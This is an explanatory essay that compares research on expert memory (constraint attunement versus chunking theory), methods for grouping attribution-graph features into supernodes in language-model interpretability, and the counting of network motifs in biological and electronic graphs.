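Each lead was reliably larger than the one below it. The experts' answers also agreed with one another more than the novices' did, and this difference was again larger on meaningful trials.

The result for faults was new, and nobody had a firm basis for predicting it. Recall of a faulty plant fell between the patterns for real chess positions, which it resembles because it is physically possible, and shuffled boards, which it resembles because it is unfamiliar.

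The experts' lead on random trials has at least two explanations. Some regularities survived the shuffling. For example, the flow through a pump still tended to exceed the flow through the later valves. Vicente also accepts that the two groups may have differed in abilities he did not measure, such as memory capacity. He found no sign that experts grouped the variables differently when recalling them. People mostly followed the order of the bars on the answer screen, so the experiment shows that experts remembered the variables better, but not that they used chunks to do so.

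### Why the advantage varies

Vicente proposed the constraint attunement hypothesis to explain these results, and he and Wang developed it in 1998. A constraint is a relationship that limits which combinations of values or positions can occur, such as the equation for the water entering a reservoir. Experts know many constraints in their field and can use them to organise what they see and reconstruct what they forget.

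*Expertise Effects in Memory Recall* (Simon and Gobet, 2000) quotes the hypothesis's central claim: "The more constraint available, the greater the expertise advantage can be." The hypothesis predicts an advantage only when the constraints matter for the goals of the field and the expert attends to them.

This explains the order of the experts' three leads in the plant. All nine kinds of equation hold when the plant works normally, all but one or two hold during a fault, and very few hold in random trials. But Vicente proposed the idea after seeing these results, so they can't count as a test of it.

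Vicente and Wang listed constraints for chess at five levels. *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, by Gobet and Waters, describes these as the board and its pieces, the rules of movement, tactics, strategies and the purpose of the game. A position from a real game obeys all of these constraints, but a shuffled one keeps little more than a realistic set of pieces, so a master should have only a small advantage in recalling it.

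In computer programming, the hypothesis predicts that experts' recall advantage will be largest on intact code, smaller on code with shuffled blocks, and smallest on code with shuffled lines. The expert's goal also matters. Vicente cites a 1988 study in which memory for abnormal X-rays improved with expertise while memory for normal ones got worse. Radiologists look for abnormalities, so the relevant constraints are the ones that mark an X-ray as abnormal.

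The hypothesis therefore ranks conditions within a field, but it has no common unit for comparing a chess position with a power plant. The words "can be" also make it hard to refute. If experts show a smaller advantage than expected, a defender can say they were not attending to the constraints, unless the experimenter measured attention separately.

### What chunking models add

Simon and Gobet agree that people adapt to the structure of their environment, but object that the hypothesis describes what experts recall without describing the process that produces it. For example, it can't predict how recall changes with viewing time because, unlike their own models, it specifies neither a limit on short-term memory nor the time needed to store a new chunk. They also point out that in 1946 de Groot had already explained chess masters' recall by meaningful groups of pieces, and that chunking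 models already absorb the constraints of chess by learning from positions in real games.

An older chess experiment shows how much the process can matter. Chase and Simon read out sequences of moves, and stronger players recalled even random legal moves better, which the experimenters had not expected. Vicente and Wang counted this against chunking theory. Simon and Gobet accept that the prediction was wrong but blame the experimenters for not running their program first. Players had 30 seconds to study the starting position and then five seconds per move, long enough to store new chunks for at least half the moves.

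Simon and Gobet are less convincing about the plant. They accept that the constraint hypothesis ranks the three conditions correctly, but they only describe what a chunking model would learn if trained on the plant's variables, and did not run one. The engineers had also not seen this plant before the experiment, so if chunks gave them their advantage, those chunks must have come from general engineering knowledge. On the X-rays, Simon and Gobet describe a test of spotting abnormal films, while Vicente describes a test of memory, so their answer does not address the result he cites. They concede that chunking theory could not predict the X-ray result without assumptions about how serious people thought each kind of mistake was.

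Vicente had already conceded in a 1992 note that the hypothesis concerns when an advantage appears, not the psychological processes behind it. Vicente and Wang later presented the hypothesis as a step towards a theory of process, and admitted that one of the ten experiments they reviewed contradicted it. Ericsson, Patel and Kintsch also criticised the hypothesis in *How experts' adaptations to representative task demands account for the expertise effect* (2000). They argue instead that experts acquire ways of storing and retrieving information that suit the tasks of their field.

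In *Revisiting the Constraint Attunement Hypothesis*, Vicente (2000) answered both critiques. He argued that only his theory of expert recall was built on a layered description of the environment, and that the rival theories had not met the standard of proof for claims about mental processes. He recommended combining the theories into one that gives equal weight to the person and the environment.

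### Boards with no kings

Vicente and Wang had proposed testing recall of truly random chess boards, with both the pieces and their squares picked at random, so that a board might have three black knights and no white king. Such boards should reflect none of the game's constraints, so Vicente and Wang predicted that experts would have no advantage. Chunking theory predicted a small advantage, as on ordinary shuffled boards.

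Gobet and Waters showed such boards to 36 players for five seconds each.

| Players | Real positions recalled | Shuffled positions | Truly random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Class A and B | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Class C and D | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

Stronger players recalled slightly more of the truly random boards. After adjusting for age and general visual memory, Gobet and Waters found that players rated 100 points higher on the British scale, about the difference between an average club player and a grandmaster, recalled 5.2% more, or about one and a quarter pieces. The chunking program CHREST had predicted 6.1%. Stronger players did not place more wrong pieces, so guessing probably doesn't explain their advantage.

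Vicente and Wang predicted no advantage, and their prediction failed on a test they had specified themselves. Gobet had helped develop the rival theory, but he and Waters took the prediction from Vicente and Wang's paper. A defender of the prediction could still argue that even these boards contain constraints, such as the usual look of the pieces. Gobet and Waters reply that weaker players also know what the pieces look like.

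The evidence for chunks is less clear. Gobet and Waters accept that strong players might just identify the symbols faster. Their program also predicted that grandmasters would recall 53% of boards on which only a third of the pieces were random, but they recalled 28%. The results fit fairly well with the broader claim of the constraint hypothesis, that experts' lead grows as material becomes more lawful. The leads were in the predicted order, although the differences between the more heavily randomised boards were too small to be reliable. Sala and Gobet use the same idea to explain why musicians keep such a large advantage on shuffled notes, but they included only fully shuffled material, so they did not test it across fields.

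For chess, the chunking account has the better record because it predicts the size of the advantage as well as the order. Neither side has shown that it can explain recall of the plant in the same detail, and an expert could well use both kinds of knowledge. Knowing the equations would help an engineer reconstruct a forgotten flow, and recognizing a familiar pattern would help him take in the settings quickly.

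### Did showing the functions help?

The functional display clearly improved diagnosis. Vicente scored diagnosis at three levels of detail, from distinguishing random and meaningful trials to naming the exact type of event, and average scores were higher with the functional display at every level.

It is less clear whether novices gained as much as experts. An analysis of average scores found no reliable difference between the two groups' gains, or even between their overall ability to diagnose the plant. Vicente then counted how many people did better with each display.

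| What people had to tell apart | Experts: better / same / worse with functions | Novices: better / same / worse with functions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and meaningful trials | 9 / 1 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Random, normal and faulty trials | 9 / 3 / 0 | 6 / 1 / 5 |
| The exact type of event | 11 / 1 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 4 |

Almost every expert gained on the two harder levels, but only some novices did, and by this count the difference was reliable. Vicente trusts the counts more than the averages because the novices' scores varied so much that the averages could hide a difference. But a gain of one trial out of ten counts the same as a gain of five. A cautious reading is that nearly all the experts could use the extra information, but only some of the novices could.

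On normal trials with the component display, novices' recall was much less accurate than experts'. Vicente suggests that the experts worked out the values they had not seen. The gap narrowed with the functional display, which showed those values. Showing functions can therefore replace some of the calculation that training makes possible, but not the knowledge of what the values imply, which may be why it helped the novices' diagnoses less.

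The experiment also gave novices little chance to learn. They received no feedback, because Vicente wanted them to remain novices, and each person spent four to six hours in total. A few weeks with the functional display might have taught them the relationships it showed. In Satchwell's experiment with flow diagrams, students had four weeks and became better at predicting what a system would do.

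The two displays also differed in how they presented information. Only the functional display had the funnel and other drawings that made relationships visible. A plain list of the 18 extra values might have helped much less.

### Recall as a test of a display

Vicente hoped recall could test how well a display supports understanding, but his results only weakly support this. He reports no difference in recall between the displays when averaged over all 34 variables, even though one display was clearly better for diagnosis. People recalled the functional variables better after seeing them on the functional display, but recalled the components better from the component display, which showed less.

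Vicente argues that the functional variables are the ones that matter. Among the 24 people, those who diagnosed better also tended to make smaller errors on these variables, with correlations of about .36 to .41 depending on the level of detail. The correlations for the components were .20 to .26. Only one of the three correlations for functional variables was significant at the usual threshold, and Vicente did not test whether the two sets of correlations differed.

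He also argues, as a thought experiment, that adding the temperatures of major cities to a display would give it more information but would not help anyone diagnose the plant. He is right, but people would also recall those temperatures better from a display that showed them. To know which kind of recall matters, a designer first has to find out which information helps people solve problems, and a test of problem solving already shows which display is better.

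One of the consistency scores was more informative. With the functional display, people's answers broke the plant's equations more often on random trials, as accurate answers would, because the plant's actual values broke them too. With the component display, the answers were about equally consistent on random and meaningful trials. People had to fill in the values they had not seen, and they probably chose sensible ones, much as a technician guesses the usual filter. They could therefore remember a random trial as more orderly than it was.

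This suggests testing the labels in attribution graphs by whether readers notice when a group of features does not behave as its label implies. Vicente could design his display because he knew from conservation of mass and energy which relationships to show. Researchers who label an attribution graph know the arithmetic of its edges, but have no equivalent laws for what its parts do.

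## Grouping the nodes of attribution graphs into supernodes

Interpretability researchers have to decide for themselves which nodes of an attribution graph belong together, because no engineer has named the parts. They group nodes that seem to do the same job under one label and call the group a supernode. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did this by hand in *Circuit Tracing*, which set out the method.

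A common test case is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model could answer "Austin" by first working out that the state is Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, or by going straight from Dallas to Austin. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced this prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model gave "Austin" a probability of about 30%.

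### Building the graph

Birardi and Paulo replaced the model's internal layers with a public set of about 2.5 million features, spread over 26 layers. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to that layer and later ones. In the models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, about a hundred features were active at each word. A node stands for one feature at one word, so a feature active at both "capital" and "state" becomes two nodes.

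The best substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small research model chose the same next word as the model on only half of their test prompts. When they study a single prompt, they therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the substitute got wrong on it. These make the totals match the model's exactly, but they have no inputs to trace back. In the graph for a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

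Freezing the flow of information between words matters little for the Dallas graph, but it can leave the interesting part out of others. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph connected the answer "B" to the "B" in the prompt but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the attribution graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ten words with a hundred active features each would make a thousand nodes, and 1,500 nodes have more than a million possible pairs.

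### Pruning by influence

Most of these edges hardly affect the answer. To find the ones that do, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes. Their program ignores the signs of the edge weights and scales the weights of the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1.

In an invented example, the output "Austin" has edges of 6 from a "say Austin" feature, 2 from a Texas feature, 1 from a Dallas feature and −1 from a feature for the word "is". Their shares of the total absolute weight are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If "say Austin" gets half its input from Texas and half from a feature for "capital", Texas has an influence of 20% directly and 30% through "say Austin", for a total of 50%. If Texas gets all its input from Dallas, Dallas has an influence of 10% directly and 50% through Texas. Its total of 60% equals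 that of "say Austin", although its direct edge to the output is only 1.

The program does this for paths of every length at once. If $A$ is the matrix of shares, then $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on, and the sum is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The program ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest until they account for about 80% of the total. Among the edges into those nodes, it keeps the ones that carry about 98% of the remaining influence.

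Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, while reducing the amount of behaviour the graph explains by only 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues consider too many to interpret all at once.

They chose the two thresholds by hand, as a compromise between keeping the important paths and getting a manageable graph. Other researchers choose differently. The Dallas graph had 1,182 features in Birardi and Paulo's study but only 42 in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which used the same model with a different substitute and kept only the nodes that made up the top 40% of the influence. The size of an attribution graph therefore depends heavily on how the researchers made it, and a claim that someone can read a 50-node graph means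 little without the pruning threshold.

### Labelling and grouping by hand

To label a feature, a researcher reads the texts on which it is most active and looks at the words it makes more or less likely. Many features in the early layers respond to particular words, while many in the late layers promote a particular next word and get labels such as "say Austin". The features in between are more abstract and take more work to label.

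The Dallas graph of Patel and colleagues has a feature for mentions of Texas and its cities, and another that is active on words such as "in" and "the" just before a place name, often that of a capital. A third feature, for the word "capital", is mostly active in texts about finance. It has nothing to do with state capitals, but it is active here because the prompt contains the word.

Attribution graphs often contain several features that play nearly the same role. Ameisen and colleagues had a model complete an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts and promoted the same later nodes. Only the first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as a unit. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, they put a feature into the Michael Jordan supernode even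 though it was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name.

They generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Beyond that, they grouped features by the texts that activated them, the words they promoted or their connections, depending on the claim they wanted to make about the model. They also tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar output weights or similar connections, but no method could produce all the kinds of group they needed. This may be because some groupings depend on already having an idea of what the model is doing. In the acronym example, the "digital" features belong together because of a first letter, and someone needs such an idea before they can tell a program that first letters matter.

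The hand-made diagram of the Dallas prompt on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share features and graphs, groups 21 features into five supernodes. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports that when Gemma-2-2B processes a reworded version of the prompt, Texas features become active before "say Austin" features, and Dallas also connects directly to Austin. Engineers and biologists call this combination of direct and indirect paths a feedforward loop.

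Birardi and Paulo found that only 30% of the influence flowing from the prompt to the answer passes through the 21 grouped features in this small diagram. When their own program grouped 458 features into eight supernodes, the share rose to 53%. The larger diagram is still easy to read, since its supernodes are "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "say capital", "say Texas" and "say Austin". But a reader who wanted to check it would have to look at more than twenty times as many features.

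### Testing the diagram

A supernode diagram is a hypothesis about the model. To test it, researchers change the activity of one supernode in the real model and check whether the later supernodes and the answer change as the arrows imply.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, ran such a test on the Dallas prompt in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They grouped the model's own neurons rather than using a trained substitute. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", Austin fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", rose to 22.1%. When they switched off a group for the first word of a capital's name, the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%. That is good evidence for the two-step account, because we would expect a model that has found the state but can't take the next step to name the state.

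Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when the flow of information between words is frozen, an intervention nearly always confirms a direct edge, since both depend on the same fixed weights. Effects further along are more informative. They removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and found a correlation of .72 between the effect on later features and the influence that the graph implied.

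The researchers also often had to push features to negative values, not just to zero, before the model's answer changed much. They suspect that the features capture only part of the model's mechanisms. A successful intervention therefore shows that a supernode contributes to the answer, but not that it contains everything in the model that performs the labeled function.

### A language model as annotator

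Fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two researcher-hours, according to a figure that Patel and colleagues cite from Anthropic's work. They handed the job to GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI. It first writes a short description of each feature, using five texts on which the feature is active and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

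1. It reads the 50 most influential features and proposes named groups, leaving out features that seem irrelevant.
2. It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to an existing group, to a new one in rare cases, or to none.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

In every phase, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the studied model's three most likely next words. The instructions limit names to five words and put features that represent a thing in separate groups from features that make the model say it. They also tell GPT-5 mini to choose the level of detail that the prompt requires, so in the Dallas graph it might group the neighbouring southern states together but keep Texas separate. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to process, and one with about 585 costs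 about 60 cents.

Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline with people on 15 attribution graphs. The developers of circuit-tracer, an open-source tool for making such graphs, had annotated them by hand. The comparison used two tests. In the feature test, a language model reads a supernode's description and picks which of ten feature descriptions belongs to a member of that supernode. In the text test, it picks which five of ten text excerpts activate members of the supernode.

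| Who made the groups | Features grouped | Groups | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
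| Pure guessing | – | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline and the people did about equally well on the text test. The pipeline's lead on the feature test probably overstates how well it groups features, because it groups them by their written descriptions and the test checks whether those same descriptions fit together. People could also group features by their connections or their role in the prompt, which the test doesn't measure.

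The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features. People grouped only about 34 features in graphs of several hundred, so many of the features they left out may have fitted their groups quite well. The full pipeline had already sorted every feature, and the nearly two thirds it left out were mostly ones it had classified as irrelevant, which makes the right answer easier to spot.

When two other language models judged the groups, the pipeline still scored higher on the feature test. On the text test, one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the human-made groups slightly higher than the pipeline's (72.0% against 70.9%).

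The pipeline also did well at finding hidden steps. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about American states and half about other countries. In 97 cases, the annotated graph had a supernode for the state or country that the prompt left out. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature that the pipeline had not grouped, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such feature. When the researchers suppressed these supernodes, the probability of the correct capital fell, and when they doubled the supernodes' activity, it rose. This is stronger evidence than the labels, since GPT-5 mini could easily have guessed "Texas" from the prompt.

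Because annotation now takes little effort, the researchers could also look for surprises. They annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia articles, had another language model rate how interesting each graph was, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model completed a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with the word "Fork". The graph contained many features for rivers, although the prompt never mentions water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The river features suggest that the model was planning ahead.

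### Where the labels fail

Addition was much harder for the pipeline. Ameisen and colleagues had already worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. In one path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to features for sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the sum at around 92, and together the paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 plus 9. The researchers warn against reading too much into this, since suppressing the final 9 gave 91 where the same logic predicts 92.

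Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts. It produced 1,885 supernodes, and a language model sorted their names into kinds.

| What the name describes | Supernodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A digit or symbol in the prompt | 1,228 | 65% |
| Saying some number | 542 | 29% |
| A step of the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Almost none of the names would tell a reader how the model adds. Gemma-2-2B may not add in quite the same way as Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the pipeline's evidence is probably a bigger problem. Ameisen and colleagues worked out what their addition features did by plotting each one's activity over all the two-digit sums. When they relied on text excerpts, as the pipeline does, they made many mistakes too, such as taking the feature for 6 plus 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5.

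When Patel and colleagues scored 20 of the addition graphs, the uninformative groups still got 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. They conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about how the model works. For example, a supernode named after the digit 4 can be coherent without explaining anything about the model.

### Grouping by behaviour

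The other two automatic methods use how a feature or neuron behaves on several prompts, rather than written descriptions of single features.

| Method | What it groups | What it compares | Where the number of groups comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model pipeline | features | written descriptions | the language model's judgement |
| Probe prompting | features | activity on four or five related prompts | fixed rules |
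| ADAG | neurons | the words that drive a neuron and the answers it promotes | the researchers' choice |

Birardi and Paulo call their method probe prompting. For the Dallas graph, a language model writes short sentences about the same concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and a program records where in each sentence a feature is most active. On the original prompt, one feature peaked on the word "is", which left its role unclear. On the other sentences it peaked on "is", "as" or "the", and most strongly just before the word "capital", so the program labelled it "say capital".

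Fixed rules sort each feature into one of four roles: detecting one word, representing a broader concept, representing a relationship, or promoting a word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Anyone can look up which rule put a feature in its group, which isn't possible when a language model does the grouping. But the researchers tuned the rules on a few pilot graphs and did not test how sensitive the groups are to the thresholds. The English rules also failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French function words.

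They tested the groups by trying to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about cities in other states. For each prompt, they suppressed that state's supernodes and strengthened the ones from the Dallas graph. This worked for 40 of the 49 other states with the program's groups. Hand-made Dallas groups did about equally well, working for 38, although the groups for the other states still came from the program. Random features never worked, and choosing the most influential features worked for at most six states.

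Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the swap worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. The 72.8% rate counts a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for the best strength. With all the groups combined at one fixed strength, the rate was 31.5%. The best-case rate also varied by subject, and was 77.8% for book characters and their authors but only 18.9% for paintings and their painters' first names.

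ADAG, the program by Arora and colleagues, compares neurons in two respects. It measures how much each word of the prompt contributes to a neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely answer. For every prompt on which two neurons are both active, it computes their similarity $a$ on the first measure and $b$ on the second, sets negative values to zero, and combines them as

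$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

before averaging over the prompts. The formula gives a low score if either similarity is low. Two neurons that respond to the same words ($a = 0.9$) but push towards opposite answers ($b = -0.8$, set to 0) get a score of 0, whereas a plain average would give them 0.45. With 64 groups, almost no pair of neurons in the same group pushed in opposite directions, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs for the standard clustering methods that they tried.

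The 64 groups were not sharply separated, though. They scored only 0.19 on a standard measure of cluster separation that runs from −1 to 1. The differences between neurons seem to be gradual, and the group boundaries depend partly on how many groups the researchers ask for.

### New groups for every prompt

A technician recognises a filter because he already knows what filters look like, whereas researchers make a supernode after they have studied the graph. The groups also change with the prompt, so one about Oakland needs a "California" group where the Dallas prompt needed "Texas". As Lindsey and colleagues point out, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

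Supernodes with the same label can contain different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher therefore could not learn to recognise a "say during" supernode by its members, and would have to recognise it by what it does.

A reader also gets less from a label than an expert gets from a chunk. When Patel and colleagues' pipeline grouped 207 features instead of 27, the number of groups barely rose, so the groups became much larger. A chess master can put the pieces of a large chunk back on the board, but someone who reads the label "Texas" on a group of 26 features couldn't list the features or say how they differ.

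ADAG is a partial exception, because Arora and colleagues form its groups over a whole set of prompts. In one case the set was about 150 variants of a prompt that sometimes got Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. One group of 13 neurons was active on the word "pills" and steered the model towards safe answers. Switching it off raised the share of harmful answers to the original prompt from 28% to 88%. Someone who worked on this problem for weeks could learn to recognise such a group in each new variant, but a different set of prompts would still need new groups.

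Researchers may also learn to recognise the kinds of nodes and how they fit together, even when the contents change. Birardi and Paulo's four roles covered the vast majority of the features in their pilot graphs, and the graphs for the capital prompts mostly share one arrangement, in which a place leads to the state or country around it and then to a capital. Someone who had read a dozen of these graphs would probably look for the middle step in the next one. The pattern they had learned would be closer to a template with slots than to a supernode.

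### Scores without readers

These studies use language models to score labels. Arora and colleagues compared one human expert's labels with a language model's for eight groups that researchers had hand-picked from the Dallas graph. A second language model predicted, from each label alone, which words would drive the group or which answers it would promote. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real values.

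| Labels written by | Which words drive the group | Which answers the group promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | .779 | .648 |
| Language model | .774 | .812 |

The comparison favours the language model because it uses the best of the model's 20 attempts at each label. For the answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the labels and made the predictions, and it may predict better from labels phrased the way it would phrase them. The score shows that a label contains information a language model can use, but a person might find a less precise label more useful or misread an accurate one.

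Interventions are better evidence about the groups because they test whether the model's answer changes. The swap experiments would have given the same results if nobody had looked at the diagrams.

None of these papers reports, among its main experiments, a controlled test of people reading graphs with and without supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues list a similar test as an open problem. They suggest measuring how long researchers take to get from a puzzling behaviour to a correct explanation, and comparing tools by how much time they save.

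Such a test would be fairly easy to mark, because researchers could check people's predictions against the results of interventions. Some people could get the Dallas graph with supernodes, and others could get the same graph with only its features labelled. Everyone could then predict what the model will say when researchers switch off the "capital" features. Satchwell's students predicted better but traced paths worse when they had ready-made groups. If graph readers are similar, the people with supernodes should predict "Texas" more often, but they may also be more likely to miss the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

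## Counting small wiring patterns in electronic, biological and model graphs

The Dallas graph contains a feedforward loop, in which "Dallas" acts on "Austin" both directly and through "Texas". The loop is a wiring motif, a recurring pattern defined by connections alone, so a program can look for it without knowing what any node means. Supernodes change with every prompt, but the same wiring motifs might recur across prompts. If a few motifs made up most of a graph, researchers could learn them once and recognise them in other graphs.

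The method for finding these patterns became well known through biology. In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) counted small patterns in gene networks, a worm's nervous system, food webs, electronic circuits and web pages. According to the news item *All in the network family*, team member Uri Alon said they were inspired by engineering, where people understand a device by breaking it into parts.

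### Counting against chance

Three nodes joined by arrows can form 13 patterns, from a chain (A acts on B, which acts on C) to a trio in which every node acts on both others. Four nodes can form 199. A program counts the copies of each pattern in the network.

A large network will contain many copies of most patterns, so the count needs something to compare it with. Milo and colleagues usually made 1,000 randomised versions of each network. Every node kept its number of incoming, outgoing and two-way connections, and only its partners changed. One way to do this is to pick two arrows, say from U to V and from X to Y, and swap their ends so that U points to Y and X points to V. After thousands of swaps, little is left of the original wiring, but no node has gained or lost an arrow. The score for a pattern is then

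$$z = \frac{\text{real count} - \text{mean random count}}{\text{standard deviation of the random counts}}$$

They called a pattern a motif if fewer than 1% of the randomised networks had at least as many copies of it, and if at least four of its copies shared no nodes. To test four-node patterns, they used randomised networks with the same number of each three-node pattern as the real network, so that a four-node pattern wouldn't score highly just because it contained a common smaller one. They acknowledged that their method would miss patterns that were important but not common.

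Ecologists had used the same score more than ten years earlier to test whether pairs of species avoid living on the same islands, as Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup (2019) point out in *Network motifs and their origins*.

A network with six nodes is small enough to check by hand. Suppose A acts on C and E, and C acts on E, which makes one feedforward loop. B, D and F form another in the same way. There are exactly 24 ways to wire these six nodes so that each keeps its numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows and no two nodes point at each other. Four of the 24 contain two feedforward loops, and the other 20 contain none. The mean is therefore 8/24, or 0.33, and the standard deviation is 0.75, so

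$$z = \frac{2 - 0.33}{0.75} \approx 2.2.$$

Four in 24 random wirings, or 17%, have as many loops as the real one, so the loop is not a motif here under the 1% rule, even though its score is above 2.

Scores also grow with the size of the network. Milo and colleagues analysed three chips with 122, 252 and 512 nodes, which contained 10, 20 and 40 copies of the same loop. The z-scores were 9, 18 and 38, although the loop was about equally common in all three. To compare networks of different sizes, Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004), in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks*, used a significance profile, which divides each score by the overall size of all the scores:

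$$SP_i = \frac{z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}}$$

Networks with scores of 3, −4 and 0 on three patterns have the same profile as networks with scores of 30, −40 and 0, which is 0.6, −0.8 and 0. Grouping networks by profile produced families that cut across subjects. One family contained the gene networks of microorganisms, and another contained the wiring of neurons and the gene networks that control development. Links between web pages were in the same family as social networks.

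### Logic chips and genes

The electronic circuits in the 2002 study were digital chips from a standard benchmark set. Each node was a logic gate, which computes something simple, such as whether both inputs are on, or a flip-flop, which stores one bit. The chips fell into two classes with different loops, as the table shows. The z-scores come from unrounded figures, so they don't always match what you would calculate from the rounded figures beside them.

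| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Loop | Real count | Random count | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes of the bacterium *E. coli* | 424 | 519 | feedforward | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| Genes of yeast | 685 | 1,052 | feedforward | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Neurons of a worm | 252 | 509 | feedforward | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Forward-logic chip s15850 | 10,383 | 14,240 | feedforward | 424 | 2 ± 2 | 285 |
| Forward-logic chip s9234 | 5,844 | 8,197 | feedforward | 211 | 2 ± 1 | 140 |
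| Fractional multiplier s208 | 122 | 189 | feedback | 10 | 1 ± 1 | 9 |
| Fractional multiplier s838 | 512 | 819 | feedback | 40 | 1 ± 1 | 38 |

All five forward-logic chips had the feedforward loop as a motif. The three digital fractional multipliers, a type of arithmetic chip, instead had feedback loops, in which A acts on B, B on C, and C back on A. Both classes had the bi-fan, where two nodes each act on the same two others, so its presence doesn't distinguish them.

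Milo and colleagues noted that genes, neurons and forward-logic chips all carry information from inputs to outputs, and suggested that the feedforward loop helps with this. Suppose A activates B, which takes time to build up, and gene C switches on only when A and B are both active. A brief pulse of A ends before B is ready, so C stays off. After a longer pulse, C switches off as soon as A disappears. The loop therefore filters out short disturbances. In the worm, many of the loops start at sensory neurons, which receive many such disturbances.

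The electronic result is less impressive than a sample of eight chips suggests, because the three multipliers look like one design at three sizes. Their number of loops doubles as the number of nodes roughly doubles. The method also treats every node alike. In a power supply, the filter capacitor and the device being powered connect the same two points, so a program that reads only connections can't tell them apart. Milo and colleagues say their approach could account for different types of node, which would help.

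### Do the random graphs create the motifs?

Randomised networks that keep only each node's number of connections don't account for other ordinary reasons a pattern might be common. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) made this objection in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, where they placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with nearby nodes more likely to be connected. Nobody had chosen any pattern for its function, but the feedforward loop, the bi-fan and a third motif from the worm's nervous system all scored above 2. Worm neurons also tend to connect to their neighbours, so the worm's motifs could be a side effect of distance.

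They also grew networks by adding one node at a time and linking it preferentially to nodes that already had many links. When every arrow ran from the older node to the newer one, the feedforward loop was always significantly over-represented. When they changed only the direction rule, choosing directions at random, the loop was significantly under-represented.

The six-node example behaves similarly. Suppose A and B are inputs, C and D are in the middle, E and F are outputs, and arrows can only run forward. This rules out wirings with an arrow between C and D. Of the 16 that remain, four have two loops. The mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.87, so $z$ for the same graph falls from 2.2 to 1.7.

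Results for real networks can be just as sensitive to the randomisation method. In *Stability from Structure* (2009), switching from one standard method to another almost reversed the result for a metabolic network, with common patterns becoming rare and rare ones common. Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, found that common patterns appear about as often in several large biological networks as in matching random ones.

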